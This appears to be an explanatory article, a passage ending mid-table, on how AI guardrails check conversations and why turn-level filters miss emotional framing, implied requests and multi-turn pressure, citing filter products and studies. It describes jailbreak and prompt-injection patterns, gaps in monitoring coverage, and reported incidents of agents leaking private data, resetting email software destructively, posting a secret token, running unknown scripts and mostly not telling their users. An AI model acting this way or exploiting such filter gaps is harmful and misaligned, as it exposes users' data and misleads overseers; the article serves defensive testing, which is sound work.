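# Detecting emotional tone, implied meaning and multi-turn pressure in AI conversations: what security monitoring misses

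## What security monitoring of AI systems records and checks

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies use LLMs to build chat assistants, and also agents, in which the model can call tools to search the web, issue a refund or run a command. Both take requests in ordinary language from people the operator does not know, and agents also read web pages, documents and messages from other agents. Some of this text is written to make the model break its safety rules, an attempt called a jailbreak. Operators therefore add guardrails, which are software outside the main model that checks messages, replies or actions and can flag or block them.

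A turn is one message to the model together with the model's reply, and a conversation is the ordered series of turns in one session. Many guardrails are turn-level filters, which judge each message or reply without the earlier turns. A conversation-level detector scores the current turn using the earlier turns as well. The difference matters when a person misuses a model by pleading, hinting, hurrying it or repeating small requests until its behaviour shifts, because none of the messages has to look like an attack. Whether a monitoring system can detect this misuse depends on what text each check receives and what the check tests for.

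### The path of one message

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support assistant, which can look up orders and issue refunds. The application first checks who the customer is and what the account may do. This access control limits the data and tools the session can reach, but not what the customer writes.

The input filter comes next. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the usual sequence for Model Armor, Google's filtering service. The service inspects the prompt (the text sent to the model), the application passes on the original or a cleaned version, the model generates a response, and the service inspects that response before the customer receives it. Bedrock Guardrails, the equivalent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works in much the same way. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, if the service finds a violation in the input, it returns a preset message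 and discards the model's output. If the violation is in the response, the service replaces the response or masks the sensitive parts.

When the AI system is an agent, monitoring can also check the actions it requests. To issue a refund, for example, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which rules can check before the application carries it out. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source guardrail system. In one of its examples, a travel-planning agent visits a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. A small classifier scans the page first and drops it if the text resembles a known attack. If the classifier misses it, a second model that reads the agent's reasoning can detect that the agent has stopped planning a trip and halt it before the request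 goes out. Meta still describes this second check as experimental.

The last two stages are the log and the alerting system that searches it. Model Armor has an inspect-only mode, which logs violations but lets the messages through, and a mode that also blocks them. The service itself stores nothing, and Google Cloud warns that the inspect-only mode gives no useful information unless the customer has turned on logging. For alerts, AWS advises operators to log prompts and monitor how often the guardrails block or mask content, because a rise in sensitive-data detections, for example, might mean that someone is trying to manipulate the system. Google Cloud shows Model Armor's findings in its general security dashboard.

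Alerts of this kind depend on earlier filters. If no filter flags any message in a conversation, the counts do not change, even when the log contains the full text.

### How each kind of check decides

The simplest checks compare text with a list. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes word filters, which block exact matches of words or phrases the operator has chosen, such as profanity or competitors' names. A regular expression, a formula for a text pattern, can match anything with a fixed format, such as a card number. These rules are fast and produce the same result every time, and a reviewer can see exactly which rule matched. They work well for data and phrases with few variants, but they miss requests that the sender rewords or only implies.

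Small attack classifiers generalise from examples instead. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It takes a single string as input and labels it benign or malicious. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override a model's existing instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or the attack would work. The first version of Prompt Guard also had a label for injected instructions, which Meta removed because the objective was too broad to be useful.

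There is a sound reason for this narrow scope. Chennabasappa and colleagues observe that common jailbreaks are explicit and follow repeated patterns. They tell the model to disregard its rules, assign it an unrestricted role, or imitate the formatting of internal instructions. A small model can learn these patterns and check for them in under a tenth of a second on a data-centre processor. On AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, Meta reports that the classifier reduced successful attacks by 81.2% and the agent's usefulness by 3%. The best non-Meta model it tested reduced successful attacks by 22.2%. But a user who describes a family emergency and asks for an exception has not tried to override any instruction in Meta's sense, so the classifier's failure to flag the message would not count as an error.

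Content-safety models classify text by subject. Llama Guard 4, an LLM with 12 billion parameters, receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation from the application. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any categories it flags as violated. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen categories, including violent crimes, child exploitation, privacy, self-harm and code interpreter abuse. Models of this type can recognise a harmful subject even in wording that no keyword list would contain. AWS and Google have similar categories, covering hate, sexual content, violence or danger, and insults or harassment. AWS also has a category for prompt attacks, which include jailbreaks and attempts to override instructions, while Google has a separate filter for them. None of the three lists includes emotional appeals or requests repeated until the model complies,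 though an insult filter might catch abuse aimed at the model. Operators can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, so they could add coercive pressure, but they would have to test how well the model applies a category it wasn't trained on.

Checks on actions do not depend on the wording of the request. A blocklist check compares each command the model proposes with operations the operator never wants, such as deleting a database, and blocks any match before it runs. The URL filter in OpenAI's guardrails library similarly checks web domains against lists of permitted and forbidden ones. CodeShield, LlamaFirewall's code checker, applies syntax-aware pattern rules in eight programming languages. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a popular post. The attack classifier does not flag it because there is no attack, but CodeShield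 rejects the code and checks each revision until the agent produces a safe one.

Action rules work best when the action is always wrong. The shop's refund is a harder case, because the assistant is allowed to issue refunds and the rule doesn't distinguish a customer who was entitled to this one from one who simply kept asking.

### What the main products receive and claim to detect

Guardrail products differ in how much of a conversation they take in. The table compares them using the makers' own documentation: Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, for the Azure service of that name; AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*; the Google and Meta documents above; and OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*.

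| Product | Text the check receives | What the maker claims it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | The user's prompt and any documents; tool responses if the operator chooses | Attempts to change the system's rules, fake dialogue inside one message, role-play, encoded text, instructions hidden in documents |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails (Converse API) | All messages in the request, unless the developer marks a part of them | Harmful content, jailbreaks, instruction overrides, attempts to extract the system prompt, chosen topics and words, sensitive data |
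| Google Model Armor | One prompt or one response | Harmful content, prompt injection and jailbreaks, sensitive data, malicious links |
| Llama Guard 4 | The conversation, with a verdict on the last message only | Fourteen categories of content |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | One string of at most 512 tokens | Explicit attempts to override instructions |
| OpenAI guardrails library, jailbreak check | Up to ten turns by default | Jailbreaks, including multi-turn escalation, social engineering and emotional manipulation |

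(A token is a unit of text of roughly four characters; the system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Prompt injection is text that plants instructions the developer did not intend.)

Google Cloud states that its Model Armor filter checks each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history. The filter also does not decode encoded text. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, which run to October 21, 2026, list two new filter versions and a much higher limit on text length during the year, but no multi-turn feature. The higher limit would let a developer paste earlier turns into one prompt, but Google does not claim that the filter can judge how a conversation develops.

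Microsoft does not say whether Prompt Shields considers earlier turns. The four kinds of user attack that Microsoft lists are all visible within a single message, including the imitation dialogue, in which the user writes a conversation into one query. Emotion appears in the list only under role-play, where a prompt assigns human qualities such as feelings to the system. An appeal to the user's own despair does not clearly fit that description.

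AWS lets developers choose how much of a conversation a guardrail checks. By default, a guardrail in the Converse API (the interface through which an application exchanges messages with a model) assesses all the messages in the request. The developer can instead mark the text to assess, and AWS recommends this for checking only the most recent message. Elsewhere AWS notes that conversational applications may need to leave out the history. The instructions are not fully consistent, since AWS first says the guardrail skips all unmarked text and then describes a word filter that still checks it. In an older interface, InvokeModel, developers must mark text for the service to filter prompt attacks at all, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The Converse guardrail does not evaluate the arguments of the model's tool calls or the results that come back, so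 it will miss pressure that another agent applies through a tool result.

A newer AWS interface accepts a sequence of messages, each labeled by author. AWS's *Concepts* describes it as detection only, meaning that it returns scores and the application makes every decision. AWS does not claim that either interface detects escalation, and a filter that receives ten messages can still check each one for the same thing.

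Llama Guard's standard prompt also includes the conversation but tells the model to assess only the last message from the user or the agent. Earlier turns can change how the model interprets that message, but it detects a gradual approach to a forbidden subject, if at all, only when a message reaches that subject. Prompt Guard doesn't have this context. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel, which helps find an attack phrase buried in a long document but still judges each segment separately.

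The software that connects an application to a filter can further limit which messages are checked. By default, Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, a plugin for a gateway between applications and models, sends Model Armor only the last chat message. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an issue report for the open-source website system Drupal, describes two guardrails that received the full chat history but examined only the last message. Even if an operator had confirmed that the full history was being sent, the filter would still have checked only one message at a time.

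OpenAI's jailbreak check is the clear exception among these products. It uses an LLM judge, a language model that an operator instructs to read and classify a message or conversation. The judge reads the recent turns, decides whether they contain a jailbreak attempt and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The guardrail fires if the confidence reaches a threshold, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration. Developers can limit the check to a single turn by setting the number of turns to one. OpenAI lists emotional manipulation among the check's targets but publishes no separate result for it.

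A ten-turn window also leaves out older turns. OpenAI separately advises developers to add a message to the conversation history only after it has passed the guardrails. That is sensible for the main model, but if a user makes five blocked attempts and then a milder sixth, the history that accompanies the sixth may include none of the first five unless the operator stores them elsewhere.

Computing demands partly explain why turn-level filters remain common. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) calculates how much text a guardrail must process in training if it learns from every stage of a conversation. The first sample contains one turn, the second contains two, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns of text in a conversation of *n* turns. The same formula applies to a detector that rereads the whole conversation after each new message. Over ten turns, it processes 55 turns of text, while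 a turn-level filter processes ten. Delay also matters. OpenAI reports a median of 1.5 seconds per check with its default model and 7.4 seconds with GPT-5, both long enough for a customer waiting for an answer to notice.

### How to measure a detector

Claims about detectors are based on a few measures, all calculated from counts of four outcomes. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 conversations are truly harmful.

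| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless conversation | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 40 of 135, or 30%, so a reviewer would open seven harmless conversations for every three harmful ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.43 here. It also has to be clear whether these measures count messages or conversations, because a detector can flag most harmful messages and still miss the conversations in which no single message is harmful.

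Precision depends on how common attacks are in the traffic. OpenAI's benchmark contained 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. At 80% recall, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, reached a precision of 96.8%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.6%. If only one conversation in a hundred were an attack, the same detector at the same setting would have a precision of about 23%. The harmless half of the benchmark may also have been easy to classify. OpenAI produced it by having a model expand ordinary, non-adversarial prompts into five-turn dialogues, which may rarely resemble conversations with upset or insistent customers.

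All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a prompt. AUROC (some sources write AUC) does not. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, it can hide how a detector performs at the strict settings operators need. Meta reports that AUROC on English prompts rose only slightly between the first and second versions of Prompt Guard, from 0.987 to 0.998, but recall rose from 21.2% to 97.5% with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts.

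OpenAI also reports AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate for its conversation-aware check. GPT-4.1 mini has an AUROC of 0.928 but caught none of the attacks in the sample at that false-positive rate. The larger GPT-4.1 caught all of them but took about twice as long.

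## Deciding what to detect: emotional framing, hints and repeated pressure

Before anyone can calculate recall or precision, they have to decide which conversations count as harmful. This is easy for a banned word and much harder for a customer who pleads with a support assistant. A single score may also cover several kinds of misuse, as the confidence value from OpenAI's jailbreak check does. But emotional wording in one request, an implied request, and pressure that builds over several turns require different amounts of text to detect. Each can also be confused with different kinds of harmless messages, and experiments have found that they affect models to very different degrees.

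### Three targets and their harmless lookalikes

Emotional framing is wording that adds guilt, fear, despair, affection or urgency to a request without changing what is requested. For example, a customer might ask a shop's AI assistant to refund a coat two months after the return period ended, and add that she has had a terrible week. With or without that detail, she is asking for a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The request and the framing are in the same message, so a turn-level filter has enough text to detect the framing if it was built to look for it.

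A distressed user with a legitimate request can look like a case of emotional framing. A man whose father has just died may write with far more despair than the woman with the coat when he asks how to return a gift he bought his father last week. A detector that scores only despair will rank him above her, although the shop owes him the refund. An alert for emotional framing therefore needs to detect both the emotion and a request that the assistant ought to refuse.

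Implied meaning is what a speaker conveys in context without stating it. A customer who mentions that a friend got free delivery last week, without saying more, is probably asking for free delivery, but no phrase in the message is worded as a request. To recognise it, a detector needs information about what the assistant can offer and often about what the user said earlier. Implied meaning also makes angry messages easy to misread. If a customer writes that the shop will be hearing from him, he might mean a complaint to a consumer body, a bad review or nothing at all, so a detector that reports a threat is adding a meaning the message doesn't state.

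Conversational pressure is repetition, escalation, appeals or group influence that push a model to change its answer or behaviour over several turns. A customer who politely asks for the same fee waiver six times is applying pressure, but none of the messages would stand out alone, so only a conversation-level detector can connect them. However, a student may produce much the same pattern by asking a tutoring model to explain one step five times because the explanation is unclear, or by insisting that its answer is wrong when it is. New information in the repeated messages can help to distinguish the two, because a student will often point to a line of working, while the customer only asks again.

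Emotional framing, hints and repeated pressure can occur together. For example, a user's sixth request for a waiver might be a guilt appeal. Labeling them separately still lets a team find out which kind its detector misses and how much effort each deserves.

### What emotional wording adds to a request

The most detailed measurement comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer or endorse a user's position when the user pushes back. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs, each from a different developer, on 200 questions ranging from common facts and logic puzzles to political opinions and personal choices.

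In each four-turn conversation, the user first asks a question neutrally, then spends three turns pushing a particular answer in fixed wording that becomes more direct each time. The user pushes a wrong answer if the question has a known answer, and an opinion or a choice if it doesn't. The researchers wrote every user message in advance, so the user never adapts to the model's replies.

Each conversation has 13 versions. In one, the user simply repeats the push for the answer and adds nothing else. The other 12 put a lead-in before the same push. Eight lead-ins use faulty arguments, such as claimed expertise, a claim that everyone else agrees, or a false claim that the model agreed earlier. The other four are emotional, expressing constant joy, constant despair, joy that turns to despair, or anxiety that turns to relief. Because only the lead-in changes, the comparison isolates its effect.

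The main outcome is the share of conversations in which the model's last reply endorses the pushed answer, excluding those in which its first reply already did. Two LLM judges labelled every reply, and the main analysis uses only replies on which they agreed. Three human annotators checked 120 of these replies, and their majority label matched the judges' label in 118.

Models adopted the pushed answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 13.2% with emotional lead-ins and 12.9% with faulty arguments. When Yang and colleagues compared conversations with the same model and question, emotional wording lowered adoption by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 4.6). Rates for the emotional versions ranged from 11.6% for joy turning to despair to 14.9% for constant despair. Only three lead-ins of any kind had higher rates than plain repetition: popularity (17.4%), time already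 invested (16.5%) and expertise (15.9%).

This is good evidence that a mild statement of feeling adds nothing to a user's insistence. It is weaker evidence about emotional manipulation in general, because each emotional lead-in is a single short sentence naming a feeling, without a plea, a story or any blame. In the condition closest to a guilt appeal, which is grouped with the faulty arguments, the user presents agreement as the only proof that the model cares about helping. That condition had the lowest adoption rate of all 13, at 9.1%, so a crude guilt appeal did not help either. The comparison condition already contains three turns of pushing, so the experiment does not measure how emotion affects a request made only once.

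A change of mood did affect some models, in the direction a defender would want. When the user moved from joy towards despair, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of the personal choice the user was pushing fell from 85% at the second turn to 30% at the third. Under constant despair, it was still 72% at the third turn. Some models also took back earlier concessions more often when the mood changed. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 19 of 34 such conversations, against 40 of 157 in the other versions, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48 of 85, against 115 of 304. Gemini 3 Flash took back none of its 35. The models may have reversed because the personal choices concerned wellbeing, and a user who has become miserable gives them grounds to reconsider their advice.

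An experiment on much smaller models found a larger effect, although its cause is unclear. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, four coding tasks with requirements that no program can meet. One was to sum a list of any length in a fixed time without a loop. The model could honestly admit that the task was impossible or take a shortcut by hard-coding answers to the tests it could see. After the first attempt, Usman sent one of eight follow-up messages with different emotional tones, then a brief closing prompt, and scored the last reply. Usman ran each tone 20 times, five for each task.

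| Tone of the follow-up | Shortcut terms in reply | Honesty terms in reply | Passed visible tests but not all hidden tests | Passed all hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Curiosity | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Shame | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Pressure | 11 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

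(All figures are numbers of runs out of 20.)

The "pressure" message produced shortcut terms in 11 of 20 runs and the calm message in none. If the runs were independent, the standard 95% intervals for the true rates would be about 34% to 74% under pressure and 0% to 16% when calm. These ranges do not overlap, so there probably is a difference, but with only 20 runs per message its size is very uncertain. The urgency message produced shortcut terms in three runs, giving a range of about 5% to 36%, which overlaps with the calm range. In a separate rerun, Usman found shortcut terms in 8 of 20 runs under pressure and none when calm. A model with 2 billion parameters produced them in 7 runs under pressure and 1 when calm.

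The main problem is the wording of the messages, which more runs would not fix. The pressure message told the model that a shortcut was acceptable, so it changed the instructions as well as the tone. It also contained two of the phrases that Usman lists as signs of a shortcut, while the calm message contained two of the listed signs of honesty. A model that simply repeated the messages would therefore have shown signs of a shortcut in the pressure condition and signs of honesty in the calm one. A stricter test is whether the code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. That happened in three runs under pressure and never in the rerun.

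The last column of the table may better show the effect of emotional tone. Since no program can meet the requirements, one that passes every hidden test must have broken them, for instance by using a loop. Programs passed every hidden test in seven to nine runs after each of the shame, urgency, threat and approval messages, and in one run after the calm message. Neither the shame message nor the approval message gave permission for a shortcut. But the calm message also stated that the constraint could not be satisfied, which is a good reason to stop writing code, so these figures do not isolate the effect of emotion either.

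### Requests that the user only implies

There is much less evidence about implied requests, and the clearest example is a single incident. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but most of the tests came from other people.

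One agent, Jarvis, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted private details. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked directly for the Social Security number contained in one of the emails. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it unredacted, with the Social Security number, bank account and medical information.

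The first refusal shows that the model could recognise the number as private. It did not apply that judgment when the user asked for an email that contained the number without mentioning the number itself. A classifier that reads only the user's messages would probably make the same mistake, because asking an email assistant to show an email is an ordinary request. A pattern rule applied to the agent's reply would be more likely to catch the number, since its format is the same however the user asks for it. Private information without a fixed format, such as a diagnosis, would be harder to catch.

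The incident does not isolate the effect of implied meaning, because the stranger had also introduced himself with a false story about working with the owner and mentioned an approaching deadline. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure rather than estimating its frequency, so this case does not show how often indirect requests succeed.

### Pushing over several turns

The sycophancy study's results by model combine all 13 versions of the conversation, so they are evidence about repeated pressure rather than emotion. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model endorsed the pushed answer in its last reply, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

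| Model | Easily checked facts | Hard logic puzzles | Unknowable quantities | Contested policy | Personal choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.0 | 57.8 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.1 | 55.3 | 24.6 | 51.4 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 94.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3.6 | 35.9 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 2.3 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 38.6 |
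| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 12.5 | 0.7 | 16.8 | 91.0 |

No model was consistently firm or consistently weak. Gemini 3 Flash almost never gave way on policy, but in more than a third of conversations it accepted an invented figure for something nobody has measured. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each factor matters by fitting a statistical model to all the outcomes and removing one factor at a time. With every factor included, the statistical model scored 0.523 on McFadden's R², a measure of fit on which 0 means the factors explain nothing. Removing the type of question lowered the score by 0.485, removing the AI model being tested lowered it by 0.139, and removing the type of pressure lowered it by only 0.009.

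Much of the difference between questions comes from how easily a model can check the user's claim. For each puzzle, the researchers calculated the smallest number of clues needed to rule out the user's answer. Models adopted that wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48.0% when they had to combine 12 or 16. On hard puzzles, models gave way in 11 of 310 conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle without pressure, and in 114 of 321 when they could not solve it. The researchers also retested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning, and neither adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle or equation. Reasoning helped less with personal choices, where there was nothing to verify, and GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed 89.6% of the choices users pushed.

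A shop's AI assistant is often in the same position as a model that cannot solve the puzzle, because it cannot check whether a customer's father has died or whether a colleague promised a refund by phone. The study did not test such claims, but its results suggest that a model is most likely to accept claims like these.

The timing gives less support to the idea that repeated pressure slowly wears a model down. In 84.0% of the conversations that ended with the model endorsing the pushed answer, it had already done so in its reply to the first push. The second push accounted for another 9.3% and the third for 6.6%. A detector that waited for several repetitions would have missed most of these changes as they happened. However, four turns may be too few to show gradual erosion, and the scripted user could not adjust to each reply.

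Checking only the last reply can also miss a temporary concession. GPT-5.6 Luna ended only 12.5% of its hard-puzzle conversations with the wrong answer, but it endorsed that answer at some point after the first turn in 59.8% of them. A chat assistant can correct itself in the next message, but by then an agent may already have taken an action such as issuing a refund.

These tests used no tools or system prompt, and no safety rule was at stake apart from whatever the models had learned in training. *Agents of Chaos* describes cases where pressure came before a harmful action. In the best documented one, an agent called Ash, also running on Kimi K2.5, had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and treated every remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted names and research descriptions from its memory, showed him what it had removed and agreed to leave the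 server. It then refused to answer other users, who were uninvolved in the dispute. It would not delete its whole memory file, and it abandoned the promise to leave as soon as its owner intervened.

This case is hard for any detector because the initial complaint was justified. A filter should not interfere when an upset person asks an assistant to remove his name. The sign of trouble is that the agent's concessions grew. Most of them appear in the agent's replies, so a filter that reads only the user's messages misses most of them.

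In another failure, a user who was not Ash's owner simply kept pressing it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but it eventually proposed resetting its email software, asked for confirmation and went ahead. It lost access to its mailbox, its owner had to repair the installation by hand, and the email remained on the provider's server. In a third case, a user blamed Ash for a privacy breach and said that time was running out. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the contents of nine.

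Northeastern University, where many of the researchers work, attributes such behaviour to sustained emotional pressure and guilt. That explanation is plausible for the privacy complaint, but the study has no control condition. The agents also complied with most requests from strangers who applied no pressure, including requests to list files and transfer data, so Ash might have handed over the list of emails if someone had simply asked.

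The same agents resisted pressure at other times. Ash refused to forge an email's sender despite flattery and repeated assurances that the exercise was harmless. Jarvis, which had given away the Social Security number, refused to alter stored emails, even after several arguments that it was allowed to. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 rejected an urgent message from someone posing as their owner. Shapira and colleagues observe that agents tended to refuse requests that looked suspicious and carry out those that looked harmless. If that holds more widely, detectors are most needed where the requested action is routine.

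All the pressure failures described here involved Kimi K2.5 agents, but the researchers report no equivalent attempts on the Claude Opus 4.6 agents, so these cases don't show that Claude withstands guilt and Kimi does not. The agents also had no limits on which tools they could use, and strangers could message them directly, contrary to the security advice for the software that ran them.

A larger test from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, measures how often AI agents complete harmful tasks that extend over several turns. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) introduces this automated test, called STING, for agents that use tools. Tanya Petersen, writing for EPFL, reports that it covered 176 harmful scenarios and several leading models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. For some models, agents completed harmful tasks about twice as often as in existing single-turn tests.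 The rate was similar in all seven languages tested.

A doubling is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since 2% to 4% and 40% to 80% would call for different responses. An attacker with several turns also has more chances to succeed than one with a single message, whatever the messages contain. Still, the result is the most direct evidence that single-request tests can underestimate the risk from an agent. The effect does not depend on emotion, so a detector built only to recognise guilt or despair could miss these conversations.

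At least one case has occurred outside the laboratory. Petersen reports that Meta admitted in June 2026 that attackers had used simple social engineering to get its AI support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. The attackers used no malicious code.

### Pressure from other agents

Pressure may also come from other AI agents. AE Studio, a US company, asked coding agents to repair a faulty pricing service and gave them a secret token with explicit instructions not to share it. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, the agents could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution. To join, they had to hand over the token and run an installation script from an unknown source.

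In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. This large difference combines the effects of the presence of a group, the offer of help and the conditions attached to it. To separate them, AE Studio would have to compare 24 agents with one agent making the same offer. The offer was also closer to a bargain than to an emotional appeal, because the tested agents stood to gain something they needed for their task.

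A second comparison is closer to emotional framing. The researchers told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents who weren't threatened. The threat was only a few words long and gave no permission to break a rule, but it coincided with a substantial rise in a risky action. The strength of this result depends on how many runs each group had and how AE Studio divided the models between the groups, which the press coverage leaves out.

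The nine models listed in Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* behaved very differently. They include three from OpenAI, two from the GLM family, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request from the group in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. The providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete result. TechRadar links the leaks to cheaper models, but a comparison of nine models cannot separate the effect of price from that of differences in training.

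DeepSeek V4 Flash was also among the models that yielded most in the sycophancy study. So was GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on hard puzzles. The overlap may be a coincidence, since GLM-5.2 held firm on contested policy, but it still gives operators reason to test these models under pressure before giving them access to anything valuable.

Only eight of the 43 agents that gave away the token told their user without being asked, although all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Those 43 must include runs outside the main 181 trials, because 15% of 181 is only 27. In another 49 runs, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026), the agents knew of the forum only from leftover notes, but 80% opened it, 59% signed up, three posted the token and five ran the script. An operator who relied on the agent's final summary would have missed most of this. A filter that checks only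 what the user types would also have missed the exchange, because it took place on a forum.

### Which pressure to look for first

The evidence conflicts most over emotional framing. A sentence about the user's feelings slightly reduced agreement in eight large models, while rule-breaking was more common among coding agents threatened with replacement. Both results could be right, because the models in the sycophancy study answered questions and had nothing to gain by agreeing, whereas the coding agents had a task to finish and were offered help that required breaking a rule. Ash was responding to a complaint about something it had done. Emotional wording may matter mainly when it gives the model a reason to act, but none of these experiments varies that reason while keeping the request the same.

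The evidence for pressure across turns is broader. It affected all eight models on at least some kinds of question, and the EPFL results extend the concern to agents carrying out harmful tasks. A defender with limited time should therefore start by analyzing the whole conversation and use emotional cues as supporting evidence. An alert based on emotion alone would probably flag many upset customers and few attacks. The evidence on implied requests is a handful of incidents, so checking what the agent sends or does is a safer first step than trying to infer what every user means.

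The distinction is most useful when a team labels its own test conversations. For each conversation, the team can record what the user wanted, whether the rules allow it, how the user asked and whether the model's behaviour changed. These labels would show that the grieving man made a permitted request with strong emotion, while the customer who asked six times showed no emotion and wanted something the shop had already refused, so a detector that flags him but not her is detecting grief.

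## Testing an existing filter for what it misses

Once a team has labeled some test conversations, it can run its existing filter on them and see which harmful ones get through. The fix depends on why the filter missed each one. Changing one setting may be enough if the filter never received the turns that reveal the misuse, but the team needs another detector if the filter can't recognize the misuse even when it receives the whole conversation.

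### A harmful conversation with no harmful turn

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a kind of conversation that a turn-level filter is bound to miss. They call the problem Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA). A conversation *S* shows it if three conditions hold:

1. The conversation as a whole violates the policy, written *y*(*S*) = 1.
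2. Every turn looks safe alone. If *g*(*t*) is the filter's score for turn *t* without its history, the highest *g*(*t*) in the conversation is below the turn threshold, *τ*.
3. The history reveals the risk. Some score *G*, which uses the earlier turns as well, reaches its own threshold, *θ*, on at least one turn.

Suppose someone asks a shop's assistant eight ordinary questions about a delivery to another customer, and the answers together reveal where that customer lives, though no single answer contains the address. The turn threshold is 0.5 and the conversation threshold is 0.6.

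| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the turn alone | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Score with the history | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The highest score for any single turn is 0.34, so the turn-level filter never fires. The score that includes the conversation history reaches 0.63 on turn 7, in time to stop the eighth answer.

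The second condition depends on where the operator sets the threshold. At 0.3, the same filter would flag turn 7, so the conversation would no longer meet the definition, but it would also flag more harmless messages. The third condition is too easy to satisfy as written, because a score that gave every turn the maximum would meet it. A useful *G* must also stay below its threshold in harmless conversations. An operator can't calculate such a *G* from the turn scores alone. A courier checking the details of her own delivery round might produce the same eight scores, and no sum or average of them would distinguish her from the person looking for an address.

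Mishra and colleagues list five ways risk can build up over a conversation. A user can divide a forbidden request into harmless parts, wear down the model's refusals, collect details about a person, gradually change the purpose of the conversation, or plant false rules in the conversation's history. Only wearing down refusals clearly involves conversational pressure, so a test made up of pleas and repeated requests would leave out most of the list.

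### Matched versions of one request

A fair test changes one thing at a time. If a filter blocks a plain request for malware and misses a tearful request for a refund, the difference might come from the emotion or from the subject. To avoid this problem, the team can write the same request in four versions and pair each with a closely matched harmless request.

The request can be a placeholder, so that the test contains no harmful text that anyone could reuse. For example, a shop might invent a staff discount code that the assistant must never give out, and add it to the filter's list of denied topics. A filter may handle an added topic less well than those its maker trained it on, so the team should also include a few requests from the maker's own categories.

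| Version | How the user asks for the staff code | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | In one direct message | The user asks for a public voucher code |
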